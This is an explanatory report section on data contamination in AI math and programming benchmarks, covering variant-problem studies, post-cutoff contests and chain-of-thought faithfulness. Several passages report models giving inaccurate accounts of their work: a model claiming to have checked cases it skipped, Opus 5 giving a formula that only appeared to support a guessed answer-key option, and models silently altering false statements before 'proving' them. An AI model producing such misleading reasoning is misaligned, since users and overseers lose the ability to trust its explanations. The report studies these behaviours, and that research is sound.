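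Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for this problem by extracting the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions. They found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution contains four equations, the share of solutions without an arithmetic error would fall from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for roughly 2 of the 8 points this model lost.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed both issues together. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares each original with its own variants, which is more sensitive than comparing two overall averages. They found a significant difference for 8 of the models. Gemma-7b was not among them, which fits the suspicion that its published score was a copying error.

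They then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For the toy problem, this gives

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1

A variant with three groups of 50 toys and a total of 300 would score about 7.6. Across the benchmark, the variants had clearly larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues took this into account, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. That doesn't prove that larger numbers caused all of the drop in those four, because adding a related factor to a statistical model also makes the remaining estimate less certain.

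Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the effect in two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, except patterns learned in training. Even in these models, the effect appeared only when the worked examples in the prompt followed the standard GSM8K wording, and it disappeared when the researchers rephrased those examples. Memorization triggered by familiar wording could cause this, but so could strong sensitivity to format, as the researchers acknowledge.

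The remaining evidence supports a much narrower conclusion than the original one. Several small models from 2024 did somewhat better on the published versions of these problems than on the variants, and in a few cases prior exposure is the best explanation. GPT-4o and o1-mini did about equally well on both. The benchmark provides little information about models that already solve nearly every variant.

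### A control with known exposure

A stronger test compares problems that a model has probably trained on with similar ones that it probably hasn't. MATH allows this because it has separate training and test parts. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds rewrite 279 of the hardest problems, 164 from the training part and 115 from the test part. The students wrote a simple variant of each problem with the same structure but a different answer. If the variants were just harder, scores should fall on both parts.

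| Model | Training originals | Training variants | Test originals | Test variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 53.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath-13B solved about a third of the original training problems but less than a tenth of everything else, so nearly all its success on the training problems came from having seen them. Llama 3.1 and NuminaMath show the same pattern more weakly. Rewriting did not create these gaps by making the problems harder, because the same annotators also rewrote the test problems and scores on those did not fall.

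Some models do not fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo each lost more than 5 points on the test part. Leaked test problems or slightly harder variants could explain these drops, and so could chance, since each test problem is worth almost a point. The model at the top of the range, o1-mini, lost nothing. Huang and colleagues found no gaps like the 58% to 80% in the earlier study of MATH, and they attribute this to newer models being more robust. Part of the difference must also come from how they tested the models, which could write out their steps and did not have to solve several versions of a problem to get credit.

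### Edits that break the method

Each of the 279 problems also has a hard variant, made with a small edit so that the original solution no longer works. The annotators might raise the degree of a polynomial, remove a symmetry or make a number too large for trial and error. The table gives accuracy over all 279 problems.

| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
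| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

Every model did much worse on the hard variants, but those variants were meant to require more mathematics, so the drop alone can't show whether the models were relying on memorized methods. To check for memorization, Huang and colleagues read 20 failures each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard variants of problems where the model had solved the original or the simple variant. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization.

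In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard variant, they present in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which divides the probability by 3 and gives 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "three people in consecutive seats" and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

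The other printed example concerns the equation ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The original task is to find all integer solutions, and the only one is 5. The hard variant replaces 4 by 9 and 2 by 3 inside the brackets, and the task is to find the smallest solution. The solutions are 10 and 13, so the correct answer is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found both solutions and gave both as its answer.

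Claude solved the wrong problem, while o1-mini did the new mathematics correctly but answered the original question. A person in a hurry could make either mistake without having seen the original problem, so calling them "memorization" is an interpretation.

If the 40% is right, misapplied habits may explain about half of the drop. o1-mini failed the hard version of 56 problems that it had solved in an easier version. Forty percent of 56 is about 22 problems, or 8 percentage points of the benchmark, compared with a drop of 16 points from the originals. The rest would be due to ordinary difficulty. But the 40% is based on only 20 failures, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

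If training on a particular problem misled a model, it should do worse on hard variants of training problems than on hard variants of test problems. The scores were 79% and 77% for o1-mini, 38% and 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 38% and 42% for GPT-4o, so there is little sign that exposure to the original problem did harm. If familiarity misled these models, it was more likely familiarity with the general type of problem, which they could have picked up from many sources.

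### Giving the old answer

Models do not often answer a variant with the original problem's answer, which would be the clearest symptom of contamination. Huang and colleagues found that none of o1-mini's 14 errors on the simple variants matched the original answer, while 9 of its 60 errors on the hard variants did. For most models, the share of errors that matched was below 10% on both sets.

They also compared each of these responses with the model's response to the original. Only one pair, from the small model Gemma-2-9b-it, was identical. In the others, the model had written a new solution that ignored or misunderstood the edit, as Claude did at the round table. So when a model gives the old answer to a changed-structure variant, it has usually solved the old problem again rather than recited a stored number.

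In a further experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, so that the model was certain to have the old method available. This helped with the simple variants, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58% to 83%. On the hard variants, o1-mini gained 24 problems it had previously failed and lost 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the misleading example. Some were probably random, since o1-mini's answers vary between attempts. A fairer baseline would be the number of results that change when the model is run again without the example. Claude gained 57 problems and lost 27, so the old solution helped it on balance, even where it did not directly apply.

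*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) uses edited AIME and MATH-500 problems to study the same tendency in models trained to reason at length. It calls this "instruction overriding", meaning that the model replaces a condition stated in the problem with the one it expects.

### An irrelevant clause

Accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic study fell most when problems included an added sentence that had no bearing on the answer. In the paper's example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 19 points for o1-preview and by 67 for Phi-3-mini. Ivanova and colleagues confirm that the drop is statistically significant for every model.

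Failing the problem with the added clause about small kiwis is poor evidence of contamination. The clause doesn't change the method, so a model that applied the familiar solution without thinking would have ignored the small kiwis and been right. The failing models changed the familiar solution to use the extra number. They may have learned from thousands of school problems that every number in the question matters, which would be a habit acquired in training rather than recall of an answer or a solution.

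*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that much of the effect came from unclear questions. Because Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, the study had Opus 4.6 write new ones, which produced drops similar to the original. The study then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. One rejected clause mentions that three of a player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could change the score. On the questions that passed, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

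The filter may make the models look better than they are. GPT-5.5 could label a clause ambiguous because it misread the clause, and the filter would then remove the questions that reveal the weakness. A second model audited the same clauses, and its labels matched GPT-5.5's only modestly. It approved about 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. But the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on that larger set, which makes the objection less serious. With only 117 questions, a true drop of a few points could still go unnoticed.

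Some of the original failures are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the problem. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the question is what he should pay *now*, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview applied last year's prices and answered $261.90. Another problem, about the cost of bread and muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, is less clear, and a model could reasonably leave out the donated items.

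### Changing the rules of arithmetic

An edit can also change the rules of arithmetic so that familiar facts no longer apply. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) does this to calculation steps from GSM8K, such as 15 + 4 = 19. In one version, the plus sign means multiplication. In another, the solver reverses the digits of each number, adds the reversed numbers and reverses the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322 and the answer is 223. The program draws the expressions and rules at random when the test begins, so no model can have memorized the test itself.

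The table shows GPT-5's accuracy, depending on how many solved examples it saw and whether the prompt stated the rule.

| Examples | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 83.7% |
| 512 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

With no rule and no examples, standard arithmetic is the only sensible choice, so the 19.8% is the share of questions for which the standard answer happens to be right, not a failure of reasoning. One of the paper's own illustrations has the same flaw as the variant with 400. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping them back gives 133, the ordinary answer.

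With few examples, models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, they did this less often, and more of their mistakes came from misapplying the new rule. GPT-5 already reached 73.3% with eight examples, so it can set aside some of the most heavily repeated facts in its training data, though not always.

Training on mathematics may make this harder. With 64 examples, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 34.7%, while the math-specialized version scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by using ordinary arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the specialized training damages general reasoning. But it may only have made the model worse at learning from examples in a prompt, which a model doesn't need to do to solve competition problems.

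### When an edit looks like a mistake

A model that recognizes a famous problem with one odd change might reasonably suspect a typo. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* similarly argues that someone who mentions undersized fruit in a math problem presumably has a reason. People routinely make such allowances, and a system that answers real users often should too.

The chain of thought can help show whether the model deliberately corrected the edited wording or failed to notice the edit. If the model writes that the question probably meant "least common multiple" and then answers 237, it has noticed the edit and made a judgment about what the user wanted. If it uses the old condition without comment, it may have missed the edit or noticed it without saying so. A tester can also tell the model that the wording is intentional. If the errors then disappear, they came more from a guess about the user's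 intention than from an inability to abandon the old method.

Faulty variants are a simpler problem, but the usual way of catching them can introduce a bias. In *MATH-Perturb*, a second annotator checked every variant, and the team then re-examined all the problems on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. This removes errors that would have counted against o1-mini but not errors that o1-mini shared, so its score may be slightly too high. Checking disagreements with several unrelated models would reduce this bias.

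### Stable scores and faithful steps

A model that does equally well on original problems and same-structure variants doesn't need stored answers to get its score. Equal scores don't show whether its written steps are faithful, though. On the version with 675, a capable model could silently work out the answer, 117, before writing anything, just as it could have worked out 237 on the original.

A falling score doesn't show that the steps are unfaithful either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's argument on the round-table variant is invalid, but it may accurately describe how the model got 1/12.

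Variants are more informative about faithfulness when testers combine them with the truncation and corruption tests. If a model still answers 117 to the variant after testers remove half its steps, it can't be relying on a stored answer to the 2025 problem, so the result better indicates how the model behaves on new problems.

The same approach could settle what happened in the Opus 4.5 transcript, where the model wrongly subtracted 1 for the empty set but still gave the right answer. A tester could write a partial solution to the version with 675 that contains the same error and have the model finish it. The faulty steps lead to 3,391/4,096, which is already in lowest terms, and to a final answer of 7,487. An answer of 7,487 would have come from the steps, and 237 would have come from memory. If the model wrote 117 without explanation, that would suggest that it had calculated the answer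 without showing the work.

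## Contests and problem sets newer than the model

A model may solve a same-structure variant by recalling the method, even though the answer is new. A problem first published after the model's training cutoff is a stricter test because the model can't have stored the answer or any published solution. If the model gets it right, it worked out the answer, applied a method learned from other problems, or guessed.

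A new contest guards against contamination only if it took place after all of the model's training data was collected. A stated cutoff may cover only part of that data, as with Claude Opus 4.5, whose May 2025 date applies to web pages. The release date is a safer guide, since a company that published a model's weights in January can't have trained them on a contest from February. Outsiders can be less sure about a closed model, which the company may update under the same name. Testers also have to turn off web search, because solutions go online soon after a contest.

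Even with a reliable cutoff, someone may have posted a nearly identical problem years earlier. The new problems may also be harder or easier than the old ones. A difference in difficulty can seriously distort an estimate of how much recall contributed when a tester compares old and new scores, though it hardly matters for testing whether a model can solve new problems.

### Allowing for a harder exam

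Suppose model A trained on last year's exam but not on this year's, and scores 80% on the old one and 60% on the new one. The 20-point drop could come from the loss of recall, from harder problems, or from both. Model B, trained later, has had the chance to see both exams, and scores 85% and 77%. If exposure helped B equally on both, its 8-point drop reflects difficulty alone. That leaves

(80 − 60) − (85 − 77) = 12

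points for A's recall of the old exam.

But exposure may not have helped B equally on both exams. The older exam has had longer to spread across the web, so B may remember it better. Part of B's drop would then also come from weaker recall, and the 12 points would be an underestimate. B's scores also need room to rise or fall with difficulty. If B scored 99% on both exams, its scores would be almost no help in judging which was harder.

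Human contestants saw neither exam beforehand, so their scores help show whether this year's exam was harder. The fair comparison is with contestants at model A's level, not the average contestant. Suppose that model A's 80% on last year's exam would have matched the top 5% of contestants, and that the top 5% scored 70% this year. Model A should then have scored about 70% too. It scored 60%, so recall probably added about 10 points to its old score.

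A 30-problem exam is small for this purpose. With one attempt per problem, the 95% margin of error on A's 20-point drop is about 23 points.

### A new match for GSM8K

The best-known early comparison of this kind used GSM1k, a set of school-level word problems that people wrote from scratch to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports dozens of models' scores on both sets. The table shows the results for five of them under one of the study's prompts.

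| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.0% | 74.6% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 76.0% | 69.6% | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8% | 87.3% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.4% | 75.1% | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small | 78.2% | 76.1% | 2.1 |

Chance could explain the drops for Llama 3 and Mistral Small, but probably not the other three, which are larger. If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost about the same amount. DeepSeek-Math and Llama 3 scored within 2 points of each other on GSM8K, but DeepSeek-Math lost 4.1 points more on GSM1k. This difference is the same kind of estimate as the 12 points in the invented example, and it is uncertain because each drop has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

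A gap like DeepSeek-Math's can arise without a leaked test. GSM8K has a separate training set, and a model trained heavily on it could learn the style of the test problems without having seen them. Either cause can make the score overstate performance on other word problems by the same amount. But the cause matters when judging whether the model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer, because a model that has learned only the style has no memorized answer to write steps toward.

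These models date from 2024 or earlier. GSM1k is no longer new to models trained since its release, and the strongest of them solve nearly all problems at this level anyway.

### MathArena and the 2024 AIME

Competitions produce new problems every year, and their organizers check that the problems are original, which saves researchers the slow work of writing a matched test by hand. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on these problems. When a contest ends, the team copies out the problems, checks them for errors and runs each model four times on every problem, using the settings its developer recommends. A program compares the final answers with the key, a language model checks the program's results, and a person reviews any disagreement. According to Balunovic and colleagues, all this usually happens within hours or days of the contest, too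 soon for a developer to have trained on the problems. The public leaderboard marks every model released after the contest.

To look for contamination, Balunovic and colleagues plotted each model's score on the 2024 AIME against its score on the 2025 exam, and drew a line showing how human contestants of equal rank did in the two years. Many models were 10 to 20 points above the line, so they did better on the older exam than the change in difficulty could explain. QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 33.3% on the 2025 exam, was about 40 points above it. The gaps between years were much smaller on the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), which is less famous and so less likely to be in training sets.

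The 10-to-20-point gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because ten points is only three problems. All the models were tested on the same 60 problems, so if the 2025 exam happened to include a few that are unusually hard for language models but not for people, every model would have moved above the line together. Such problems can't explain QwQ's result, which was far above those of models tested on the same exams.

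Some of the inflation may come from selection rather than memorization. Balunovic and colleagues count it as contamination when a developer uses a benchmark to choose settings or to decide which version of a model to release. A developer that trains ten versions and releases the one with the best 2024 AIME score will report an inflated result, even if none of the ten was trained on the problems.

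QwQ's result also affects how to interpret the Putnam study, where the model had one of the lowest rates of unfaithful shortcuts, at one in 115 correct solutions. Those problems were old and public too. If the model knew many of the solutions in full, it would have written sound steps without working them out, and its low rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves on new problems.

Despite contamination on the 2024 exam, some models could solve new problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, released days before the 2025 AIME, scored 86.7% on it at its high setting, slightly above the 84.4% that Balunovic and colleagues give for the top 1% of human contestants. DeepSeek R1, also released before the exam, scored 70%. GPT-4o, from the previous generation, scored 11.7%.

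### Problems that were already online

A problem can be new to a contest and still closely match one already online, as eight of the 2025 AIME problems did. In one of them, an isosceles trapezoid with area 72 has an inscribed circle of radius 3, and the task is to find *r*² + *s*², where *r* and *s* are the lengths of the parallel sides. The height is 6, so *r* + *s* = 24. When a circle touches all four sides, the two pairs of opposite sides have equal sums, so each slanted side is 12. By Pythagoras, the square of half the difference between *r* and *s* is 144 − 36 = 108, which gives *r*² + *s*² = 504.

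The match is a question on Wyzant, a tutoring site, about an isosceles trapezoid with an inscribed circle of radius 10 and an area of 510. Its parallel sides add up to 51, and each slanted side is 25.5. A model that had memorized that page would have the two facts needed to solve the contest problem, but not its answer, 504. Because the web already held a variant with the same structure, a correct answer to the contest problem shows that the model can apply the method to new numbers, but not that it could have found the method.

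Such matches are more likely to have helped weaker models, because most were for easier problems, which strong models would have solved anyway.

### How the 2025 AIME aged

The 2025 AIME was a clean test for every model available when it took place that February, including Qwen2.5. By November, Anthropic found, rephrased AIME questions and solutions were in Opus 4.5's training data. That model scored 92.77% on the 2025 exam without tools and 100% with Python.

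In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% without tools, or about one wrong answer in 480, and again warned that contamination may have inflated the score. Newer web pages can't explain the 7-point rise over Opus 4.5, because Anthropic says the web data for both models ends in May 2025. Opus 4.6 may have been more capable, retained more from the same pages, or learned from newer material of other kinds. It also ran at its maximum effort setting, while Opus 4.5 was limited to about 64,000 tokens of thinking.

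o3-mini scored 86.7% on these problems before any solutions existed, and Opus 4.6 is probably at least as good at such problems, so leaked material is unlikely to have added more than about 13 points to its score and may have added almost nothing. More importantly, nobody can now use these problems to check how Opus 4.6 reaches its answers, because it may have had the answer to any one of them from the start.

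By then the exam had also stopped separating strong models from one another. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its AIME benchmark because the top models are nearly perfect on it. The median human contestant gets between 4 and 6 of the 15 problems right.

### New final-answer problems in 2026

The following year's contests were nearly as easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, from which MathArena uses 33 problems. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, about two months after both contests, so by the release-date standard these scores are less secure against contamination than o3-mini's was in 2025. *USA* describes the HMMT set as fresh only for models whose training data predates the contest, a condition that other researchers can easily overlook when they reuse the set.

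In August 2025, MathArena also built a harder set, called Apex, from difficult contest problems published that year. It kept the 12 that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 all failed in all four attempts. The best score on Apex has since risen to 80%, but the problems were public for months before the newest models came out, so recall could explain part of the rise.

To avoid contamination, the ArXivMath benchmark draws new questions each month from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted the month before. A model reads each full paper and checks for near-copies by rejecting any question whose answer someone could infer from earlier work. After all the checks, including human review, about 30 of roughly 200 candidate questions remain. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the questions from January to April 2026.

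Anthropic used the June 2026 edition to test Claude Opus 5 because the model's stated knowledge cutoff is May 2026. Opus 5 scored 90.8% on the edition's 49 problems without tools. Researchers sometimes present results in talks before they post a paper, so a few answers might have been available earlier, but a few answers could hardly account for such a high score.

### Contests that require proofs

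Remembering a final answer earns few marks in proof contests, because graders mark the whole argument, usually out of 7 points, and many problems have no numerical answer. A model that writes "*n* = 1" and then claims to have examined the other cases, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the 2024 Putnam, would lose most of the marks. A memorized proof could still earn full marks, so the contest must also be newer than the model.

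In March 2025, MathArena's graders scored models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and the best model released before the exam got just under 5%. Models of the same generation had scored 70% to 87% on the AIME a month earlier. Since both exams were new, contamination can't explain the difference. The models could find many correct answers but couldn't write proofs that experts would accept, although the USAMO problems are also harder. GPT-5, released that August, earned 38% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but only when the best of 32 proofs was picked for each problem. One judge estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

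Results on the 2026 USAMO, also held in March, were very different. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Section 6* and those for Claude Opus 4.8 come from *Claude Opus 4.8*, two pages that reproduce results from Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 card on May 28.

| Model | Date of the model's card | USAMO 2026 | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 98.2% | MathArena |
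| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 97.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 96.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 95.2% | MathArena |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 74.4% | MathArena |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 47.0% | MathArena |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 came out before the exam, so their scores are uncontaminated. For models released afterward, whether contamination is possible depends on the training cutoff. *Section 6* describes the exam as later than Mythos Preview's cutoff. Opus 4.8 came out two months after the exam and scored 27 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which scored 69.3%. Its score is harder to interpret because either better reasoning or exposure to published solutions could account for the gain.

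The gap between Opus 4.6's 47% here and its 99.79% on the 2025 AIME does not show that the AIME score was mostly recall, because models in 2025 had an even larger gap between two exams that were both new.

### How reliable the grading is

Proofs take judgment to grade, and language models now do much of the grading. For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft a marking scheme from reference solutions, which the team then revised heavily. Gemini also rewrote every proof in a standard format so that style would not sway the judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 then graded each proof separately. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted. If not, each judge saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest revised score counted. People then reviewed every solution, but for the two geometry problems they relied mostly on the judges to find errors because many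 proofs ran to pages of algebra.

Using one judge would have been risky. Opus 4.6's proofs scored 47.0% after human review, but Gemini had given them 66.1% and Opus 4.6 had given its own proofs 58.9%. GPT-5.4 had matched the reviewers exactly. Taking the lowest score brought the panel's result to 46.4%.

Anthropic followed a similar procedure for Mythos Preview, and *Section 6* cautions that two of the three judges were Anthropic models. But a lenient judge has limited effect when the lowest score counts, because one strict judge is enough to bring the result down. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6, 42.3%, was lower than MathArena's.

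The organizers of the December 2025 Putnam gave MathArena the problems at the time of the contest and graded the solutions themselves, knowing that they came from AI. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a system that repeatedly checks and improves its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. It's hard to see how contamination could have affected this score unless the exam leaked.

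The 2026 IMO gives similarly strong evidence for Opus 5. The contest was held on July 15 and 16, about two months after the model's stated cutoff, and Anthropic published the system card on July 24. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each of the six problems without tools. A solution counted as correct only if all three models on a grading panel accepted it, and all 24 passed. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The total was 42 points, and a gold medal required 29.

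This result also weakens the case that contamination explains the high USAMO scores earlier in the year. It shows that a model released two months after Opus 4.8 could solve equally difficult problems that were certainly newer than the model itself, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 had never seen the USAMO problems.

### Problems with no published answer

Open problems have no known answer for a model to have memorized, so testing on them doesn't require trusting a cutoff date. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, and they can't have done so by recall. A model can still guess a yes-or-no answer, so only a proof or counterexample counts as evidence.

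Lists of open problems can be wrong, however. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. This was useful, but retrieving published solutions doesn't show whether the model could have proved the results itself.

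Erdős problem 281, which concerns sets of numbers defined by their remainders, is a less clear-cut case. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof in January 2026, and readers then noticed that the result follows from two theorems published decades earlier. But the model's proof took a different route, so the existence of an earlier solution doesn't show that a model copied it. To decide that, someone has to compare the arguments, just as they would compare a model's response to a variant with the published solution to the original.

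In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, with a proof that appears to be new. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, thought the proof might be "from The Book", Erdős's phrase for the most elegant possible proofs. Lichtman knew the subject well enough that he would probably have recognized an argument from the existing literature.

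A new proof may still combine known methods, as most human proofs do. Solved problems are also a poor basis for estimating how often a model succeeds, because people seldom announce failures. The research group Epoch AI has built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that gives every model the same list of unsolved research problems. Each problem can serve as a clean test only until someone publishes a solution.

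### Why ability does not settle faithfulness

These results leave little doubt that the strongest models of 2026 can solve hard problems they have never seen, but the results don't show how a model reached its answer to a problem it may have seen. Opus 5 could certainly work out the probability in the 2025 AIME problem about divisors, but it could also have memorized the answer, 237, and a flawless solution would be consistent with either.

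Skill on new problems also doesn't guarantee honest explanations. The system card that reports Opus 5's perfect IMO score also describes the working capital question, where the model guessed which option the answer key had and gave the user a formula that appeared to support it.

MathArena measures something similar with BrokenArXiv, a set of false statements made by altering results from recent papers. Models are prompted to try to prove each statement. They get full marks for recognizing that it is false or saying that they can't prove it, and partial credit for silently changing it into a true statement and proving that instead. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16% and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. These statements have no published proofs, so a model that claims to prove one has produced a misleading argument without help from contamination.

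Faithfulness tests need new problems too. A truncation test of Opus 5 on the 2025 AIME could not separate remembered answers, silent calculation and real dependence on the written steps. The 49 ArXivMath problems from June 2026 are better suited because they have definite final answers and are newer than the model's cutoff. If Opus 5 gave the same answers to these problems after half its written steps were removed, it would be unlikely to be recalling published answers. The estimate would be rough with so few problems. Programming contests offer a much larger supply because they publish dated problems all year.

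## New programming problems

In a programming contest, the answer is a program, and the judges run it on hidden test inputs. A model can pass from memory only if it remembers a whole program that produces the right output for every input, whereas on an AIME problem remembering one number is enough.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Given two strings of zeros and ones, *S* and *T*, the task is to find the fewest digits of *T* that must change for *T* to appear inside *S*. If *S* is 0011 and *T* is 101, the answer is 1, because changing the first digit of *T* gives 001. A program could slide *T* along *S* and count the mismatches at each position. But *S* can have a million digits, so this could take 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. The standard solution uses the fast Fourier transform,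 a well-known method for computing such sums quickly, to find all the mismatch counts at once.

Memorizing the "1" from the example does not help a model, but a model that has memorized an accepted program can print it with an explanation of the Fourier method. The explanation may be entirely correct even though the model never used the method to find the program.

Changing the numbers in a math problem can expose a memorized answer, but this doesn't work for programming problems, because a memorized program that passes the hidden tests already handles different numbers. Testers have to change the task itself or use a problem newer than the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that editing 89 SWE-bench-style tasks in existing code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the edits may also have made the tasks harder.

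The same paper shows that a model can memorize nearly an entire set of programs. It gave base models a few solved examples and a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to recite other HumanEval problems with their reference programs, and even reproduced the misspelling "examble". Across all its runs, it recited 96.3% of the set. When the paper counted every recited problem as wrong, the model's score fell from 100% to 3.66%. ERNIE solved all six problems it did not recite, so 3.66% was the highest score it could get under this rule and isn't an estimate of its ability.

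### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest pre-2021 problems on the contest site Codeforces, but none of 10 recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, followed this up by testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used 765 older and 72 newer problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code.

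The models had to write programs for the Codeforces problems, and the researchers measured the share of tests each program passed. For Project Euler, the models gave only the final answer, so a model could answer correctly by remembering the number.

Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If the models relied on recall, they should have done better on problems that appeared more often, but only on those from before the cutoff. GPT-4's results on Codeforces fit this pattern after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test on the older problems and no change on the newer ones. This effect is small and would raise a 50% chance of passing only to 51%. On the older Project Euler problems, the same rise went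 with 48% higher odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Neither model solved any of the 72 newer Project Euler problems.

The larger effect on Project Euler fits the idea that a number is easier to memorize than a working program, though the sites differ in other ways too. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because many recent Project Euler problems are very hard to solve without running code.

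The evidence for GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker. Its odds on Codeforces rose by 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, and the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats every test as independent, although tests of the same program tend to pass or fail together. Neither model was better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems, which is surprising if copying strengthened the models' memory of them.

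### Scores by month

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that lets testers choose problems by date. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on LeetCode and AtCoder, with about 17 tests per problem. They had 52 models write ten programs for each problem and measured the share of programs that passed every test.

Some models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their training. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its stated cutoff. The table shows the largest drop, which was in a DeepSeek model, and a milder one in Mistral's Codestral. It also includes results from *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), which tested GPT-4o in four programming languages.

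| Model | Problems | Earlier problems | Later problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Base-33B | LeetCode, May and September 2023 | about 60% | about 0% |
| Codestral | LiveCodeBench, before and since February 2024 | 36.5% | 28.3% |
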